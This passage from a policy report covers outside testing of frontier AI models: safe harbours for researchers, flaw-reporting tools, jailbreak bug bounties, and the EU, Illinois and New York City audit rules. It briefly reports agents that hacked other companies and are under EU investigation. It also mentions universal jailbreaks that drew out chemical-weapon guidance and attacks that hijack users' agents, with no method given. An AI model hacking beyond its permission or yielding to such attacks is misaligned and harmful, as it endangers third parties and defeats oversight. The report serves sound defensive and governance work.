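The first is a **legal safe harbour**. The developer would promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any conflicting terms of service. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer could not be the only judge of good faith. A developer also cannot protect researchers from criminal law. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images for any purpose, so researchers who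 want to test for them need the government to grant them protection.

The second is a **technical safe harbour**. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to suspend accounts over such research, and would restore any that it suspended wrongly. This is harder to arrange because a researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts. To address this, universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys, with each body responsible for any misuse of its keys. Another solution is a transparent appeals process, preferably with independent reviewers.

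Developers worry that criminals would pose as researchers. The proposed answer is to judge people by their conduct afterwards. Someone who extracted instructions for a weapon and never reported the flaw would have broken the disclosure policy and lost all protection. This works well for lawsuits, since a promise not to sue gives a criminal no new access to the model. It works less well for suspensions, because a suspension can stop an attacker before they get the instructions, and judging them afterwards is too late. It would make sense to require advance approval for weapons research and rely on appeals against suspensions for subjects such as bias, where a mistaken decision does less damage.

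### From report to repair

Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. In 2025 more than 30 researchers proposed that companies give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose flaws publicly, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Shayne Longpre was again the lead author. Stanford HAI describes the first of the proposal's three parts as a standard report form with rules for acting in good faith.

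Longpre and others have since built a free tool for such reports. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, drew on a survey of 12 existing reporting systems and the advice of 49 experts. With this tool, a flaw would go from report to repair roughly as follows:

1. The researcher answers a few questions that classify the flaw. If it involves child sexual abuse material, the tool refuses the material and directs the researcher to the authorities.
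2. The researcher fills in six required fields, and up to 30 in all if they are relevant.
3. The tool suggests developers, security coordinators and incident databases that should receive the report, and the researcher chooses among them.
4. Each developer confirms the flaw, decides how serious it is and works on a repair, while the researcher keeps the details confidential.
5. The researcher publishes once the developers have repaired the flaw or the agreed period has ended.

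FLARE-AI handles only the first three steps, and the others depend on the developers' cooperation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. When they released FLARE-AI in July 2026, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

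Both of Longpre's proposals borrow from software security. Since 1988 a coordination centre called CERT/CC has taken reports of software vulnerabilities, arranged repairs with the affected companies, and published the details after a limited period, so no single company can keep a finding secret indefinitely.

A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but a model has no such lines to correct. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since a new filter can stop a known attack while the model still contains the dangerous knowledge. The flaw may therefore be only partly fixed when a 90-day deadline arrives, and publishing the details could then help attackers.

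An attack on one company's model often works on others. When many software products contain the same faulty code, companies can look up which products contain it, but to find out which models share a weakness, somebody has to test each one. Every affected developer also has to keep the weakness secret until the slowest has fixed it, and no developer can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

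Attacks on models also depend more on chance. OpenAI's safety bounty pays for an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent only if it works at least half the time. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, but a criminal who tried it on 1,000 people would still hijack about 100 agents.

### What developers accept

The largest rewards are for ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that OpenAI had more than quadrupled its typical rewards for the more serious ones. Programmes for flaws in the models themselves are narrower:

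| Programme | What it accepts | Top reward | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, and evasion of account controls, but not jailbreaks | Not stated | By application |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement that covers even repaired flaws |
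| Anthropic, hacking | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | Open to anyone; researchers can publish after agreeing on the timing |
| Google, AI products | Attacks on users' accounts and data, but not jailbreaks | $20,000 | Users report other problems through the product |

OpenAI opened the safety programme in March (OpenAI, 2026) and doubled the reward for biology in July (OpenAI, 2026). Under the confidentiality rule in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies may not be free to warn the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to let researchers warn governments and other affected developers, and describe the flaw in general terms once it has been fixed. They also propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, to grade jailbreaks and coordinate the response. At present, developers grade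 the reports themselves and have a reason to play down serious ones.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons. This claim seems too strong for biology, because Anthropic has a public form for reporting universal biological jailbreaks. The claim better fits Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI. In October 2025 he sent the company's safety address evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

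Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty because it considers a reward programme the wrong way to handle content problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Few companies have clear rules. Of the 264 AI vendors covered in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), only 46 acknowledged AI vulnerabilities in their disclosure programmes and took steps to encourage reports.

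Legal protection has improved less than the rewards. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the scope remained ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) promised not to sue researchers who acted in good faith "in our sole determination", the kind of condition that Longpre and colleagues had criticised, and excluded red-teaming of its models from the policy. That wording stayed in place until Anthropic moved the programme in May 2026. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for many companies, published a standard promise for them to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, and to relax some of their terms. HackerOne does not mention account suspensions in its announcement, so the promise may cover only half of the 2024 proposal.

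Opening these channels to everyone can also bring a flood of AI-generated reports. GitHub, the code-sharing site, split its bug bounty into a public and a private programme after receiving one, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes similar trouble at Google. Developers can reasonably demand a working demonstration of a flaw before spending time on it. OpenAI now pays more for high-quality reports, which gives researchers a reason to supply one.

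## When do laws and pledges require outside evaluation, and do such rules work?

A developer can refuse nearly every outside test described so far, except tests of products already on sale, but a law can make testing mandatory. As of December 2026, Illinois is the only American state to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. The European Union expects outside testing before release, but mainly through a code that developers choose to sign.

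| Rule | Who it covers | Outside check | Starts | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Independent evaluation of each serious risk, with two exceptions | Published July 2025 | None of its own, but breaking the AI Act behind it brings a fine |
| EU AI Act | All developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | The European Commission may test models or appoint experts to do so | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
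| Illinois | Developers with very large models and over $500 million in revenue | A yearly independent audit | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California | Much the same companies | None, but they must describe how they use outsiders | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York State | Much the same companies | None | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
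| White House Accord | Companies that joined | A pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators | 2026 | None |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring software | A yearly audit for bias | July 2023 | $500, then up to $1,500 for each later violation |

### The European code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but does not specify who does the testing. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must test the model for these risks themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it.

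An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. It must know the risk well, have experience testing models and protect confidential information. The developer must give it adequate access, computing power and time. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks.

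Developers can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on the risk in question. This applies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the model scores at most negligibly higher on quick benchmarks, and nothing else known about it suggests more danger. The exception is sensible for small updates, but quick benchmarks can miss hidden knowledge. In the biology test by Che and colleagues, a model that scored no better than guessing recovered nearly all its knowledge after a little extra training.

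The other exception applies when a developer searches early and still finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are few experienced evaluators, developers could use this exception often. The European think tank interface recommends making outside assessment the default, with a failed four-week search as the only exemption. It also wants the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, to accredit evaluators.

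A developer that uses an exception must justify it in a report to the AI Office. If it uses outside evaluators, it must explain why it chose them, describe the access it gave them and pass on any available reports. These duties make the exceptions harder to use carelessly, but the information goes more to the regulator than to the public.

The code also protects research after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. This comes close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024,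 and it includes a publication deadline, which Transluce's published terms with OpenAI lack. However, each developer sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the protection does not cover every researcher with an account.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. In its *General FAQ*, it tells other developers to demonstrate compliance by other means.

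There is little public evidence on how well Appendix 3.5 works. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, both well short of the code's 20 days. This suggests that the code has not yet made long evaluations normal. It does not prove that either developer broke the code, since the 20 days are an example of adequate time and other evaluators may have had longer.

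### What the Commission can do itself

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office test a model when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 92*). An alert from a panel of scientists can prompt such an investigation. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, so it doesn't have to rely on evaluators that developers choose.

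The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which are much stronger than any voluntary agreement described so far. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the full access the developer's employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which protects secret test questions. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation.

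The developer can object to an expert but can't veto one. When judging independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This covers recent ties that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, misses. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably wise, because a ban would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators.

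*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists refusing access as grounds for a fine in itself. The maximum fine in the European Commission's *Article 101* rises with a company's turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

However, the law allows the Commission to evaluate a model but does not require it to, so a developer can release one without the Commission ever testing it. The first serious case is also likely to test how far the law reaches. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such internal testing. If they are right, the Commission will have trouble acting at the stage of development that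 worries many evaluators most. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could begin in December.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers, and the first to require an outside audit, when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law takes effect in 2027, but the framework and audit rules do not apply until 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

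Each of these companies will have to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and follow it. Every year it must hire an auditor to check that it has met this and related duties. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any important deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and discloses conflicts of interest. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, explaining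 the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

The law gives auditors a better claim to information than most evaluators have had. But auditors check whether a company does what it promised, and the company writes most of the promises. For example, a company could promise in its framework that outsiders will test models "as appropriate", release a powerful model with no outside test, and record that it did not think one appropriate. The auditor could still find the company fully compliant.

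According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate" in their safety frameworks, while OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". This wording gives developers useful flexibility, since a minor update may not need weeks of testing. The promises would be easier to audit if the frameworks also stated which changes always require an outside test and how long the test must last.

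Three other provisions weaken the audit. The state's copy is also redacted, so officials may not see the evidence behind a serious finding. The company does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, although the attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework. The law protects what safety staff tell officials, their superiors and certain colleagues, but it does not mention what they tell the auditor, which staff may well want covered explicitly after the dismissals at OpenAI.

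The penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Bad publicity from a failed audit may therefore matter more than the fine.

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law depends on a profession that does not exist yet. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover how to conduct an audit, but there are no agreed rules for what makes a frontier model safe. The delay until 2028 gives evaluators and accounting firms time to prepare, and a guaranteed market may persuade more of them to enter the field. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law.

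**California and New York.** In most other respects the three state laws are very similar. All require a published safety framework, transparency reports, assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious incidents (DLA Piper, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit (Cooley, 2026), but California requires large developers to explain how they use outsiders to assess risks and to disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new model. A developer can meet the disclosure requirement by reporting that no outsider was involved, which is still useful to readers who would otherwise have to guess.

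### Pledges and pressure in Washington

No federal law requires outside evaluation of frontier models. Companies have pledged under the White House Accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI counts its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments, although the company set their scope and can refuse requests for access. The pledge evidently leaves developers a lot of freedom to decide what fulfills it.

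Government testing is also formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but stated that it created no licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

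If that is right, developers face some of the pressure of a compulsory system without the protections of a statute, which normally sets out what the government may demand, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same test to every company or whether a model that passed was safe.

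### What happened in New York City

New York City already has compulsory audits for a much simpler kind of AI system. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain an independent audit of certain software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the software.

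The auditor mainly has to compare how the software treats people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. Suppose it selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so women have an "impact ratio" of 0.75 (15% divided by 20%). American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software unless another law prohibits it. The audit also doesn't have to check for bias by age or disability, or test whether the software picks good employees.

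In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. Nobody can tell how many of the employers without a posted audit were breaking the law, because some may not have used the software it covers.

An employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other factors. A company whose recruiters glance at every score could decide that the law does not apply and post nothing, and outsiders could not tell whether it had broken the law.

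Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided they weren't covered. Published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with or studied the law. They concluded that vague definitions had left software vendors, employers and auditors to decide for themselves what the law meant. Auditors also had trouble getting data, because the employer must commission the audit but the vendor often holds the data.

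Enforcement was weak too. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mostly on complaints and received two in the law's first two years, according to a review that the New York State comptroller published in December 2025. The low number is unsurprising because a rejected applicant usually can't know that software made the decision. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about the law were misrouted.

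The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They could only call these potential because, like the students, they had difficulty establishing who was covered. Even so, the gap shows how much a regulator can miss when it lacks the expertise or willingness to look closely.

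The size of the fines was probably not the main problem. Each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so a year of daily use could in theory cost an employer about $546,500 (one fine of $500 and 364 of $1,500). But an employer that doesn't expect anyone to check for violations has little reason to worry about this sum.

The newer rules for frontier models avoid some of these faults and repeat others:

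| Fault in Local Law 144 | Illinois | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether they are covered | Numerical thresholds, and a public list of companies that have registered | Developers judge whether an exception applies, but must justify it to the AI Office |
| No pass mark | Largely the company's own framework | Developers set their own limits for acceptable risk and must defend them |
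| Auditors struggle to get information | A legal right to what the audit reasonably needs | Adequate access under the code, and compulsory access for the Commission |
| The regulator waits for complaints | The state receives every audit report, with redactions | The AI Office receives a report on each new model and can test it |
| The audited company chooses the auditor | The same | The same under the code, but not when the Commission appoints experts |

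Illinois should at least be able to tell whether a company has failed to obtain an audit, because the law will cover few companies and each must register and submit a report. Judging the quality of an audit will be much harder, and the attorney general will share that job with a state emergency management agency that has no track record in AI.

### Who should do the checking?

Lawmakers can let the company choose its auditor, as Illinois does. They can instead restrict that choice to licensed private verifiers or give the work to government evaluators.

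| | Auditor hired by the company | Licensed private verifier | Government evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can pay for the best people, if the client wants a thorough audit | A licence sets a minimum | Knows national security threats, but pays less |
| Legal powers | A right to information only if a law grants it | The same, and can report violations to the licensing body | Can compel access, if a law allows it |
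| Political pressure | Little | Indirect, through the licensing body | Strong |
| Main risk of capture | Wants the client's next contract | Competes with other verifiers to please clients | Depends on companies for information and staff |

Having the company hire its own auditor is the quickest option to set up because it needs no new public body. It is also the weakest option when judgements are subjective and the company can easily find a more lenient auditor.

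Licensing helps only if someone enforces it, and certification did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest while the factories chose them. A licensing body for AI would therefore have to assign verifiers or repeat some of their tests, as well as check their qualifications. It would also need people who could recognise a bad evaluation, so the government would still need experts if it used private verifiers, though fewer of them.

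Government evaluators can have the strongest powers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place them inside AI companies, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. They could examine internal models before release and return without an invitation.

But the draft is far from becoming law, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer. The government would also need many more evaluators than CAISSI, the federal testing centre, employs. If the evaluators lack experience, a company's staff will have to explain the records to them, and the evaluators may gradually adopt the company's view of its risks.

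In the United States, political pressure on evaluators is a bigger worry than a shortage of skill, because money can fix a shortage. Officials have already asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. An administration with evaluators inside every leading company could learn the secrets of firms it disliked, delay their models, or approve a model it wanted for the military without proper scrutiny. Fixed terms for the evaluators' director, published criteria, a duty to publish findings, and a right of appeal to a court would limit these abuses.

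The Commission decides what to examine and compels access. Outside specialists can do the testing, and the developer does not choose them. This arrangement is closer to the system that worked in Gujarat than anything in American law is. It is still open to political pressure, for example from governments that want to protect a European developer or avoid a trade dispute with Washington.

Illinois could improve its rules most by letting the state assign the auditor and pay for the audit from the fees it will start charging developers in 2027. The EU could require Commission testing for models that go well beyond anything already on the market. Neither change would require a large permanent staff of government evaluators, but both would need a public official who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one.
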